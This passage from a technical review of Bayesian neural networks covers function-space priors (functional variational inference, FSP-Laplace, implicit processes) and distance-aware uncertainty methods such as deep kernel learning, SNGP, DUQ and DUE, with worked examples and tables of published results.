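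Periodic units also don't help with nonstationary targets, and they require changing the architecture, when the main reason for tuning the weight prior was to keep an existing one. Someone who keeps ordinary units can at least detect the problem by recomputing the distance at points well outside the tuning range. A large value there shows that the prior has drifted from the target, but this check doesn't correct it.

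### Tuned priors in simulation-based inference

Scientists often have a simulator that turns parameters into observations and want to find which parameters could have produced a given observation. In simulation-based inference, a neural network learns from simulated examples to output a probability distribution over the parameters. If each simulation takes a lot of computation, there are few examples, and the network tends to be overconfident.

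Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, judge such a network by its calibration. A network is calibrated if, for example, its 95% regions contain the true parameters 95% of the time. They want a weight prior that makes the network calibrated before training, so that training on little data starts from a sound position.

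The target is a Gaussian process over the network's output, which is the probability density of a parameter value given an observation. Its mean is the simulator's own prior over its parameters, and its kernel is built from RBF kernels. Averaging over this process gives back the mean, so before training the model's prediction is the simulator's prior, whatever the observation. That prediction is uninformative but perfectly calibrated, because the true parameters are draws from the same prior. The calibration comes from the mean function and would hold with any kernel.

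They fit the weight prior to this target by minimising the KL divergence, using an estimate of the entropy's gradient. The measurement points are random parameters and observations from the ranges the simulator can produce, so tuning requires no simulations if those ranges are known. The match can't be exact because the Gaussian process can take negative values and a probability density can't. The simulator's prior is uniform and the standard deviation of the Gaussian process is half its mean, so about 2% of its values at any point are negative.

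They tested the tuned prior on a standard benchmark in which the network infers two parameters from eight numbers. Before any training, it was almost perfectly calibrated. Plain Gaussian weight priors were not calibrated at any of the standard deviations they tried.

The advantage persisted after training on small datasets. On the benchmarks, the networks with the tuned prior were cautious rather than overconfident with as few as about ten simulations. However, they learned slowly, and needed many more simulations than ordinary networks to give high probability to the true parameters. Reducing the weight of the prior term in training to a hundredth sped up learning, but sometimes made the predictions overconfident again.

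A plain Gaussian prior could come close to these results, but only with a carefully chosen standard deviation. Choosing it by trial and error needs extra test simulations, and simulations are scarce here. In a cosmology problem with up to 1,800 training simulations, the full-strength prior gave poor predictions, so Delaunoy and colleagues had to use the weakened version. Its predictions remained cautious where a single network's were overconfident, and a few hundred simulations were enough to make them informative and calibrated.

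## Applying a Gaussian process prior during training

A weight prior tuned before training can match the chosen Gaussian process only as closely as the network's weights and activation function allow. Another approach uses the Gaussian process itself as the prior and compares the network's functions with it while fitting the data. The network then only has to represent the posterior, and no weight prior has to match the kernel.

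### The objective

Variational inference approximates a posterior by the best member q of a simpler family of distributions. For a network, q usually gives each weight an independent Gaussian with a trainable mean and variance. Training maximises

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The first term rewards weights that fit the data, and the second penalises distance from the weight prior. The objective never exceeds the log marginal likelihood and equals it only when q is the exact posterior.

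Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, moved the second term from weights to functions:

E_q[log p(D | f)] − KL(q(f) ‖ p(f))

Here q(f) is the distribution over functions that the random weights produce, and p(f) can be any Gaussian process. A function has infinitely many values, so neither distribution has a density to put into the usual KL formula. Sun and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between q(f) and p(f) equals the supremum, roughly the largest value, of the ordinary KL divergence over all finite sets of measurement points.

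### Why the divergence is infinite

Suppose a network has a single weight and outputs f(x) = w at every input. At one input, the distribution of its output can match the prior exactly. At two inputs one length scale apart, its outputs are always equal. Under an RBF prior with variance 1, the difference between the two values has variance 0.79, so they are equal with probability zero. The KL divergence is infinite because the network puts all its probability on pairs of outputs to which the prior gives none.

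*Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt, Ober and colleagues, 2020) proves this for networks in general. At k + 1 inputs, the outputs that a network with k weights can produce form a surface of at most k dimensions, which has zero volume. A Gaussian process gives that surface zero probability if it is non-degenerate, meaning that its covariance matrix is invertible at arbitrarily large sets of inputs, as it is for the RBF kernel. The proof covers ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks of any depth. Adding weights doesn't remove the problem, since a network with a million weights still has it at 1,000,001 inputs.

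The divergence is infinite for every setting of q, so it can't be used to tell a good approximation from a bad one. It is also infinite between the distributions over functions defined by two one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of different widths, because on a line a network with k units almost surely has k + 1 linear pieces. But networks can still approximate Gaussian processes well. Burt and colleagues give the example of random Fourier features, which work in practice although their KL divergence from the exact process is infinite.

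### Comparing at a finite set of points

Sun and colleagues knew that the divergence could be infinite, and their algorithm uses a finite set of measurement points at each training step. It estimates the gradient of the network's log density from sampled functions, as one of the KL methods for tuning a weight prior does. When the prior is a Gaussian process, they also add a little noise to the function values to keep the calculation stable.

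"Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks" (Sun et al., 2019) first tried choosing the input points that maximise the divergence between the posterior and the prior, as its theorem suggests. Those points tend to lie close to the training data, where the posterior differs most from the prior, so nothing made the network follow the prior elsewhere and it generalised poorly. The paper then switched to a batch of training inputs plus random points from the region where predictions were wanted.

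If the points include every training input, the objective is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. With small batches it isn't, and Sun and colleagues increased the weight of the KL term to limit overfitting. On a protein dataset with about 36,600 training examples and batches of 500, this gave the KL term about 73 times the weight it had in the original objective.

The method can impose a prior that the architecture doesn't favour. Trained on 20 noisy observations of a sine wave with a prior combining periodic and RBF kernels, a ReLU network with five hidden layers continued the wave outside the data much as the exact Gaussian process did, with slightly smaller uncertainty. The method had a lower error than a standard variational network on four of five small regression datasets (2.38 against 3.17 on Boston, for example) and a higher error on the fifth, wine quality. On the protein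 data, the two had practically equal errors.

Burt and colleagues tested the method on linear models with fixed features, where the exact posterior is known, because good test scores don't show that the approximate posterior is accurate. Every version that used a finite number of measurement points overfitted to some degree. Drawing new points at every step worked better than keeping one fixed set, and estimating the gradient from samples usually made the result worse. With a fixed set, the prior constrains only the combinations of weights that affect the outputs at the chosen points. The data alone determine the others, as in training without a prior.

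### Divergences that stay finite

One repair is to give the prior and the posterior the same network. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that the divergence between functions is then no larger than the divergence between weights, which is finite. To estimate it, they use local linearisation, which replaces the network by its tangent at the mean weights m:

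f(x; w) ≈ f(x; m) + J(x)(w − m)

where J(x) holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the weights are Gaussian with covariance S, the linearised function is a Gaussian process with kernel J(x) S J(x')ᵀ, so the KL divergence at any finite set of points has a formula. But the prior again comes from a distribution over weights, so this method can't impose an arbitrary kernel.

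Wild and colleagues (2022) instead replaced the KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance, which remains finite even when one distribution lies on a lower-dimensional surface. For the constant network with a standard Gaussian weight, the 2-Wasserstein distance from the RBF prior at the two inputs is 0.64. Their network supplies only the mean of an approximate Gaussian process, so the model is no longer a Bayesian neural network.

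In *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, Cinquin and Bamler (2024) keep the Bayesian network, linearise it, and allow any Gaussian process prior with finite average variance over the input region. With M measurement points and a small positive constant γ, they add γM to the diagonal of both covariance matrices before computing the KL divergence. This is equivalent to adding independent noise to both sets of function values, so neither distribution is confined to a surface. The table shows the effect for the constant network at two inputs.

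| Noise variance added to both | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 1.37 |
| 0.0001 | 3.65 |
| 0 | Infinite |

In this example the part that grows doesn't depend on the variance of w, and the best variance is 0.80 at every noise level. This helps explain why training with a finite version can work. In a real network, the surface of possible outputs changes with the weights, so γ can influence the result. Cinquin and Bamler's estimate of the regularised divergence has an error of order 1/√M, with a constant that depends on γ. The objective no longer bounds the marginal likelihood, so they justify it as a penalised fit to the data. In their experiments the method reproduced the smoothness and periodicity of the chosen priors.

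### FSP-Laplace

*FSP-Laplace* (Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) uses a Laplace approximation with a Gaussian process prior. It first finds a single best function and then estimates the uncertainty around it, so it doesn't need a divergence between two distributions.

The most probable function needs a special definition, because functions have no density to maximise. They use the weak mode, a function f* for which no other function has a larger probability of being nearby. More precisely, one compares the probability of a small ball around any other function with that of an equal ball around f*, and the ratio must not exceed 1 as the balls shrink. For a Gaussian process prior with mean m and kernel k, minimising the following gives a weak mode of the posterior:

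−log p(D | f) + ½ ‖f − m‖²

The norm comes from the kernel and is large for functions that the prior makes implausible. In general it has no closed form for a network, so they approximate its square at a set C of measurement points by

(f(C) − m(C))ᵀ K(C, C)⁻¹ (f(C) − m(C))

With an RBF kernel of variance 1 and two inputs one length scale apart, ½fᵀK⁻¹f is 0.53 for the function values 1 and 0.8, and 2.06 for 1 and −0.8.

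Restricting the search to functions the network can represent brings back the zero-probability problem. Cinquin and colleagues relax the restriction and prove that the solutions approach minimisers over the network's functions as the relaxation tightens. They conjecture, but don't prove, that these minimisers are weak modes of the restricted posterior.

The theory also assumes that the network's functions have a finite norm under the prior's kernel. A sufficiently differentiable network meets this condition for Matérn kernels. Nontrivial ReLU and tanh networks don't meet it for the RBF kernel, because functions with a finite RBF norm are smoother than any function these networks compute. The exact penalty is then infinite, and its estimate keeps growing as the measurement points become denser, so the finite number of points is part of the regularisation.

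The method has five steps:

1. Choose a Gaussian process prior. In most of the experiments, its settings came from maximising the marginal likelihood.
2. Train the network on batches of data with the penalty added, drawing new measurement points at every step.
3. Linearise the trained network around its final weights.
4. On a larger, fixed set of points, compute the weight precision J(C)ᵀ K(C, C)⁻¹ J(C) that the prior implies, add the curvature from the data, and invert the sum. A low-rank approximation avoids storing any of the large matrices.
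5. Remove the most uncertain weight directions until the posterior variance at every measurement point is no larger than the prior variance.

Step 5 is a heuristic to guard against numerical error. In an exact linear model with Gaussian noise, data can't increase the variance, but here rounding errors can make it grow very large.

The tests on scientific data used informative priors. For carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa, the prior used a kernel that Rasmussen and Williams designed for this dataset, and the models trained on the first 70% of the record and forecast the rest. For the ocean task, the models trained on 20 velocity measurements from the Gulf of Mexico and were tested at 544 other locations. The table gives the mean squared error and the test log-likelihood (higher is better).

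| Method | Carbon dioxide, error | Carbon dioxide, log-likelihood | Ocean, error | Ocean, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSP-Laplace | 8.90 | −6,015 | 0.0169 | 0.28 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 38.38 | −13,595 | 0.0184 | −35.3 |
| Laplace with a weight prior | 28.26 | −16,140 | 0.0320 | −126,845 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 35.66 | −2,124 | 0.0131 | −0.51 |

On the carbon dioxide data, FSP-Laplace had by far the lowest forecasting error, but all the networks underestimated the noise, so the exact Gaussian process had the best log-likelihood. On the ocean data, the Gaussian process had a lower error than FSP-Laplace but a worse log-likelihood.

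The advantage shrank on 11 standard regression datasets, where the researchers had no special knowledge to put into the kernel. FSP-Laplace tied with Sun and colleagues' method at an average log-likelihood rank of 1.64, ahead of the Laplace approximation with a weight prior (2.73) but behind a single trained network (1.36). FSP-Laplace (rank 1.82) was also no better than the ordinary Laplace approximation (1.73) at detecting unfamiliar rows of data.

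### Software and methods from 2025 and 2026

The *laplax* library now provides FSP-Laplace for models written in JAX, a Python framework for numerical computing. Its 2025 paper plots results for Matérn and periodic priors on a noisy sine wave but reports no scores for them. For ordinary Laplace approximations on the same problem, the average negative log-likelihood ranged from 0.45 to 4.36, depending on how the user approximated the curvature and tuned the settings. Comparing a function prior with a weight prior therefore requires tuning both equally carefully.

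Variational implicit processes avoid the infinite divergence in another way. An implicit process is a distribution over functions that one can sample but whose density is unknown, such as the function prior of a Bayesian neural network. The original 2019 method draws a fixed set of functions from the prior and models the posterior as weighted sums of them. With enough data, the posterior can therefore lose its uncertainty everywhere, as also happens with too few random Fourier features.

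Ortega, Masegosa and Nielsen (2026), in *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes*, draw a new prior function g for every posterior sample and correct it. With one anchor input z, the sample is

f(x) = g(x) + [k(x, z)/k(z, z)] (u − g(z))

where u is a new value at z, drawn from a distribution that training fits to the data. Suppose the kernel is RBF, g(z) is −0.5 and u is 1. The correction is 1.5 at z, 0.91 one length scale away and 0.02 three length scales away. Beyond that, the sample is simply a draw from the prior, so the predictions revert to the prior without any measurement points far from the data.

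The approximate prior and posterior use the same construction and differ only in the distribution of u, so training needs only a finite KL divergence between two Gaussians. If the prior is a Gaussian process, the method reduces to a standard sparse Gaussian process and needs no network. For other priors, the method estimates k from sampled functions. If that estimate is accurate, the approximate prior keeps the original mean and covariance. Ortega and colleagues describe the results on regression, classification and forecasting as broadly competitive with existing methods.

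Function priors can also come from simulators. Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (*Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, 2025) run a rough simulator with random parameters and add a Gaussian process to account for what the simulator leaves out. They train a set of networks against samples of this prior at random measurement points. With two observations of a sine wave, a plain Gaussian process prior gave an inaccurate mean and wide error bars away from the data, while a simulator of sinusoids gave an accurate mean and narrower error bars. Adding the Gaussian process helped on a simulated pendulum, but a prior from the simulator alone worked as well on a race car, a greenhouse and a model of gene expression in cells.

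In a neural differential equation, the network gives the rate of change of a system's state, and a numerical solver turns it into a trajectory. A Gaussian process prior on the trajectory is intractable because it would have to pass through the solver. Lee, Koo and Kim (2026), in *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction*, therefore put the prior on the rate of change. They keep the usual weight prior and add a penalty equal to the negative log density of a Gaussian process at 20 to 50 measurement points. This penalty is always finite. The resulting function prior combines the weight prior and the Gaussian process, so it differs from the Gaussian process alone.

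They tested this on 40 ship trajectories from New York harbour. The average position error over ten minutes was 3.03 km with the weight prior alone and 2.66 km with the best function prior. The spread between trajectories was about 1.7 km, and the NLPD barely changed (18.90 against 18.96), so the evidence for better uncertainty estimates is weak.

### Where to put the measurement points

A straight line with two random weights shows how much the placement of the measurement points matters. Suppose the target is an RBF prior with variance 1 and length scale 1, and there are no data. The line can match this prior exactly at two measurement points, so the KL divergence there is zero. The table gives the resulting standard deviation of the line, which should be 1 everywhere to match the prior.

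| Measurement points | At x = 0 | At x = 1 | At x = 10 | At x = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 6.6 | 19.7 |
| −10 and 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.2 |

Outside the range of the measurement points, the line's uncertainty depends on the form of the model, not on the kernel. A ReLU network has the same problem because it also continues in straight lines. FSP-Laplace gives no variance to weight directions that don't affect the outputs at the measurement points, so the network can instead be overconfident outside that range. With a periodic prior, FSP-Laplace produced periodic functions only within the range of the measurement points.

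The usual method is to draw points uniformly from a box that extends half the data's range beyond it on each side. Half the points fall within the data's range when there is one input dimension, but only one in 1,024 does when there are ten. Sun and colleagues include training inputs in every set, so some points are always near the data. On the small regression datasets, they used 20 training inputs and only five random points per step, so the prior has little influence far from the data at any one step.

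Spacing also matters because points many length scales apart are nearly independent under an RBF prior, so the penalty there limits the function's size but not how much it wiggles. If a region is ten length scales wide in each dimension, covering it with one point per length scale takes 10 points in one input dimension and 10 billion in ten. Drawing new points at every step covers more of the region over time, but not enough to make up this difference.

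For images, the type of measurement point can matter more than the method. Cinquin and colleagues trained FSP-Laplace with either random pixel values or images of handwritten Japanese characters as measurement points. The table shows how accurately a single uncertainty threshold separates MNIST digits from FashionMNIST clothing, for networks trained on one or the other.

| Training images | Random pixels | Japanese characters | Laplace with a weight prior |
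|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.895 | 0.977 | 0.907 |
| Clothing | 0.797 | 0.994 | 0.801 |

With random pixels, the function prior gave no gain over a weight prior. The character images resemble the unfamiliar digits in the second test, and the penalty pulls the network's outputs on such images towards the prior mean. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from training with suitable examples of other images. Lee, Koo and Kim found a similar but smaller effect. Position error was 2.66 km with points near turns and slowdowns, compared with 2.80 km with points spread over typical ship states.

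The extra computation comes from evaluating the network at every measurement point and factorising the kernel matrix. Adding 400 points to a batch of 100 makes each training step take about five times as much computation. Factorising the matrix is trivial for 50 points but takes about 330 million operations for 1,000. A fixed set of points needs only one factorisation, but Burt and colleagues found that fixed sets led to more overfitting. For images, Cinquin and colleagues used 25,000 points in the covariance step, where the full kernel matrix would take 5 gigabytes in double precision. Their low-rank method let them run every experiment on one graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory.

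Plots of sampled functions along a line that leaves the data usually show whether the points are poorly placed. If the points cover too small a region, the error bars narrow or widen abruptly at its edge, or a periodic pattern stops there. If the points are too sparse, the sampled functions don't have the kernel's smoothness. In Cinquin and colleagues' tests, three or five points still gave useful uncertainty but didn't reflect the prior accurately, and the rough Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 needed more points than the RBF kernel. An exact Gaussian process with the same kernel, fitted to a few hundred training examples, gives a reference for how quickly the error bars should widen.

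## Using an RBF kernel on features the network has learned

An RBF kernel treats two inputs as similar if they are close together, but for images and text, distance between raw inputs is a poor guide to similarity. Adding 0.15 to every pixel of a 784-pixel image barely changes how it looks, but moves it by 0.15 × 28 = 4.2. Turning 15 black pixels white, which can be enough to make a handwritten 3 into an 8, moves it by only √15 ≈ 3.9. Word counts have the same problem. "The drug is safe" is one word away from "the drug is not safe" and has no words in common with "this medicine poses no danger".

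A trained network's learned features usually give a better measure of distance. Let g(x) be these features, the outputs of the last hidden layer. An RBF kernel on the features is

k(x, x') = s² exp(−‖g(x) − g(x')‖² / 2ℓ²)

This is a valid kernel for any g, since the features are just another set of inputs.

### Deep kernel learning and its overfitting

Deep kernel learning trains the weights of g together with s, ℓ and the noise variance by maximising the marginal likelihood. Each weight gets a single value, like any other kernel parameter, and only the Gaussian process on top is Bayesian. A prediction needs one pass through the network. For large datasets, most versions use inducing points, a small set of artificial inputs whose function values summarise the data, and maximise a lower bound on the marginal likelihood.

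Developers of deep kernel learning expected the complexity penalty in the marginal likelihood to prevent overfitting. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, tested this on 200 data points with one input variable, using a ReLU network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 units. The fitted curve was jagged and extrapolated wildly. The same network trained on squared error overfitted less, and a plain RBF Gaussian process fitted the data well.

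"The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning" explains why training the network by maximizing the log marginal likelihood can overfit. Suppose a variance s² scales the whole covariance, including the noise. At the best s², the data-fit term equals −n/2 for n observations, whatever the kernel. Kernels then differ only in the complexity term, which improves as the data points become more correlated. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the learned correlations were close to 1 across the whole input range.

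Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that the best s² depends on the kernel and the outputs, so the complexity term still contains a measure of fit. They add that if the argument were right, ordinary RBF kernels would always end up with very large length scales.

Two observations are enough to check the objection. The table gives the log marginal likelihood, up to a constant, maximized over s² with the noise variance fixed at s²/10.

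| Correlation between the two points | Outputs 1 and 0.8 | Outputs 1 and −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.28 |
| 1 | 1.50 | −1.31 |

The objective penalises correlating points with different outputs, as Wilson, Hu and colleagues argue. But it also rewards correlating any two points whose outputs are similar, and a flexible network can move such points together however far apart their inputs are. An ordinary RBF kernel can't do this because it can adjust only its length scale.

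Ober and colleagues found the same overfitting on real data. On five regression datasets, models trained on all the data at once usually overfitted more than ordinary networks did. Training on small random batches generally gave better test results, even though it usually reached a lower marginal likelihood. The table shows the average test log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 for different batch sizes (higher is better). Accuracy was about 79% in every case.

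| Model, starting from a trained network | Batches of 100 | Batches of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output layer, trained further | −2.30 | −2.88 |
| Gaussian process on frozen features | −1.14 | −1.07 |
| Gaussian process and network trained together | −1.13 | −1.45 |

With the larger batches, it was better to train the network normally, then freeze it and fit only the Gaussian process. Wilson, Hu and colleagues also list this option. Another is to maximise the conditional marginal likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts some of the data given the rest, and so gives less weight to predictions made from the prior alone.

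### Feature collapse

A network can learn to ignore anything that doesn't help with its training task. As a result, it may map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse. The distance between the two inputs in feature space is then zero, so the RBF kernel can't distinguish them.

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which the inputs x₁ and x₂ are both standard Gaussian and the label depends only on the sign of x₁. The point (1, 1000) is extremely unusual, but a network can classify the training data perfectly while ignoring x₂.

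The earlier example had a single observation under an RBF kernel (s² = 1, ℓ = 1, noise variance 0.01). If we apply the same kernel to the features and put the observation at (1, 0), the posterior variance at (1, 1000) depends on how much of x₂ the features keep.

| Features | Feature distance from (1, 0) to (1, 1000) | Posterior variance at (1, 1000) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| x₁ and 0.003x₂ | 3 | 0.9999 |
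| x₁ and 0.001x₂ | 1 | 0.64 |
| x₁ only | 0 | 0.0099 |

Even a weak dependence on x₂ restores the uncertainty. Whether the model should be uncertain here depends on what x₂ means. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that an extreme medical reading deserves attention, while the temperature on a distant planet doesn't. The training labels contain no information about which case applies.

Maximizing the marginal likelihood can make feature collapse worse, because it favors kernel matrices with small determinants, and points with nearly identical features produce such matrices. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports a deep kernel model that classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but whose uncertainty separated them from SVHN house numbers no better than chance (a detection score of 0.498).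 A version with constraints on the network scored 0.959. The two versions had different architectures, so the constraints may not explain the whole gap.

### Constraining distances inside the network

The usual remedy is to require that the network roughly preserve distances. A bi-Lipschitz function satisfies

L₁ ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x')‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x'‖

for some positive constants L₁ and L₂. The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features.

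Residual networks can satisfy this condition. Each residual block computes x + r(x), where r is a small network. If r never stretches a distance by more than a factor α < 1, the block scales the distance between two inputs by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. Stacking blocks multiplies these bounds, as the table shows for ten blocks.

| Limit α on each block | Smallest possible L₁ | Largest possible L₂ |
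|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 |

With α = 0.5, two inputs 1,000 apart could still have features only 1 apart. The bounds therefore guarantee little in a deep network unless α is small, and a small α restricts what the network can learn.

Spectral normalisation enforces the limit by estimating each weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. If the norm exceeds a chosen value c, the method scales the matrix so that its norm is c. The guarantee requires the stretch of each r to stay below 1, but the 2021 paper used c = 3, the lowest value that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. The network's downsampling steps, which reduce the resolution of the image, aren't bi-Lipschitz either. So spectral normalisation makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

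Spectral normalisation also conflicts with the reason for using learned features. It ties distances between features to Euclidean distances between raw inputs, which are a poor measure of similarity for images. A strict constraint would reproduce that measure in the features, while a looser one lets training reshape the distances but permits more feature collapse.

### SNGP

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) combines this constraint with an approximate RBF Gaussian process as the output layer. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, build it as follows:

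1. Apply spectral normalisation to the hidden layers after every training step.
2. Pass the features through 1,024 random cosine units with fixed weights, which approximate an RBF kernel with length scale 1. The logit for each class is a weighted sum of these units.
3. Train the hidden layers and the output weights together with the usual classification loss.
4. During the last pass through the data, compute the precision matrix I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ for each class, where Φᵢ holds the cosine outputs for training example i and pᵢ is the predicted probability of that class. Its inverse is the Laplace approximation to the covariance of the output weights.
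5. For a new input, compute the mean and variance of each logit and average the class probabilities over them.

The table shows their 2020 results on CIFAR-10. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The last two columns give the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting unfamiliar images, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Calibration error | Calibration error, corrupted images | Detecting SVHN | Detecting CIFAR-100 |
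|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.781 | 0.835 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.964 | 0.888 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.025 | 0.178 | 0.974 | 0.859 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.029 | 0.175 | 0.976 | 0.887 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.990 | 0.905 |

Calibration improved only when the two components were combined, but each component alone gave much of the gain in detection. SNGP took 6 milliseconds per image, compared with 38 for the ensemble. Liu and colleagues chose a detection score that they had found to work better for models of this kind, which may favour SNGP in the last two columns.

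They also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise which of 150 services a user's request concerned, and tested how well it detected requests that fitted none of them. The detection score was 0.897 with an ordinary output layer, 0.941 with the Gaussian process layer and 0.969 with SNGP.

The random cosines bring back variance starvation. In a one-dimensional regression, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained SNGP on 1,000 and then on a million points. With a million, its error bars were as narrow in regions without data as in regions with data. In classification this should happen more slowly, because an example that the model classifies with probability 0.99 adds only 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01 to the precision, compared with 0.25 for one at 0.5.

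### DUQ

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), from the 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues, uses an RBF without a Gaussian process. Each class c has a centroid e_c, a running average of the transformed features of its training examples, and a trained matrix W_c. The score for class c is

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c g(x) − e_c‖² / 2nσ²)

where n is the length of the centroid and σ is a length scale. The model predicts the class with the highest score, and a low highest score signals uncertainty. There is no prior or posterior, and according to *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty software, DUQ doesn't separate epistemic uncertainty from noise in the labels.

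To prevent collapse, DUQ adds a penalty whenever the gradient of ΣK_c with respect to the input has a length other than 1. This penalizes scores that are flat or too steep at the training inputs, but it does not constrain directions perpendicular to the gradient. In the toy problem, a score that changes at rate 1 along x₁ and ignores x₂ incurs no penalty. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that collapse remains mathematically possible and justify the penalty by its results.

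In 2020 tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, DUQ's detection score was 0.927 with the penalty and 0.861 without it, compared with 0.906 for an ordinary network and 0.933 for an ensemble of five. The penalty lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and made each training pass nearly four times as long.

DUQ has been harder to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until spectral normalisation replaced the gradient penalty. But Liu and colleagues reached 78.5% accuracy with it on CIFAR-100, close to the ordinary network's 79.8%, so the outcome depends on the implementation.

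### DUE

Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), from a 2021 paper, returns to deep kernel learning but adds spectral normalisation, including for the batch normalisation layers. It uses inducing points instead of random cosines, so an input whose features are far from every inducing point keeps its prior variance, however large the dataset is. The length scale starts at the average distance between the features of randomly sampled training inputs.

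Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, and training took only 3% longer than for an ordinary network. The table gives the 2021 results, all with the same type of network.

| Model | Accuracy | Detecting SVHN (detection score) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.2% | 0.932 |
| DUQ | 94.9% | 0.940 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 |
| DUE | 95.6% | 0.958 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 96.6% | 0.967 |

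DUE also works for regression. On a benchmark for predicting how individual patients respond to a treatment, van Amersfoort and colleagues passed 10% of the cases to an expert and measured the error on the rest. Choosing those cases at random gave an error of 0.91, and choosing the most uncertain ones gave 0.48. For an ensemble of five networks, the errors were 1.14 and 0.76.

### Later comparisons

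Besides detecting images from another dataset, uncertainty can be used to tell correct predictions from wrong ones. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) examined whether it does so when images are blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted. The methods they tested included Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions made with randomly chosen units switched off, and deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and measures how unlikely a new input's features are.

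| Model | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.782 | 0.762 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | Did not converge |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 |

SNGP beat the ordinary network but not dropout or the ensemble. DDU, which relies entirely on the location of the features, did worst. Postels and colleagues argue that features also contain information irrelevant to whether a prediction is correct. They think SNGP does better because its uncertainty comes from the predicted class probabilities.

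They also used SNGP to label every pixel in images from a driving simulator. They describe SNGP as consistently better than the ordinary network, but on this task SNGP scored 0.853 and the ordinary network scored 0.854.

Stronger distance constraints did not reliably improve performance. On rotated digits, the strength of DUQ's gradient penalty had a correlation of −0.83 with the quality of its uncertainty estimates. Postels and colleagues suspect that the Euclidean distance used in these constraints isn't meaningful for images.

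A July 2026 review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still ranks SNGP among the strongest methods that use a single model, but notes that it misses the uncertainty between separate solutions. Another training run might have found different features and made different predictions.

### Is a Bayesian last layer enough?

A Bayesian last layer, as in SNGP or a last-layer Laplace approximation, ignores uncertainty about the features. With an ordinary output layer, the kernel is also linear in the features, whereas SNGP's kernel is approximately RBF.

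In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Joseph Wilson and colleagues compared linearising a network in its last layer with linearising it in all the weights. Their theory compares the resulting kernels by marginal likelihood, for random networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of data points. Linearising in all the weights had an advantage only when the data points greatly outnumbered the hidden units, and in their experiments this advantage disappeared after training. Across regression, classification and language tasks, the last layer gave equally good uncertainty estimates with much less computation.

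The last-layer model and the full linearisation can differ when features collapse. For example, the network f(x) = v(a x₁ + b x₂), trained on 1,000 observations of y = x₁ with noise variance 0.01, has v and a near 1 and b near 0. Under standard Gaussian priors, the posterior variance of each of v and b, with the other weights fixed, is about 0.01/1,000 = 10⁻⁵. At the input (1, 1000), the last-layer model has a standard deviation of about 0.003, because its only feature is x₁. The full linearisation also includes uncertainty in b, which x₂ multiplies by 1,000, so its standard deviation is about 3.2.

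This example has far more data points than hidden units, which is the case where the theory favours the full version. There was no gap in the experiments, which suggests that trained networks rarely discard information so completely, or that the benchmarks contained few inputs that would expose it.

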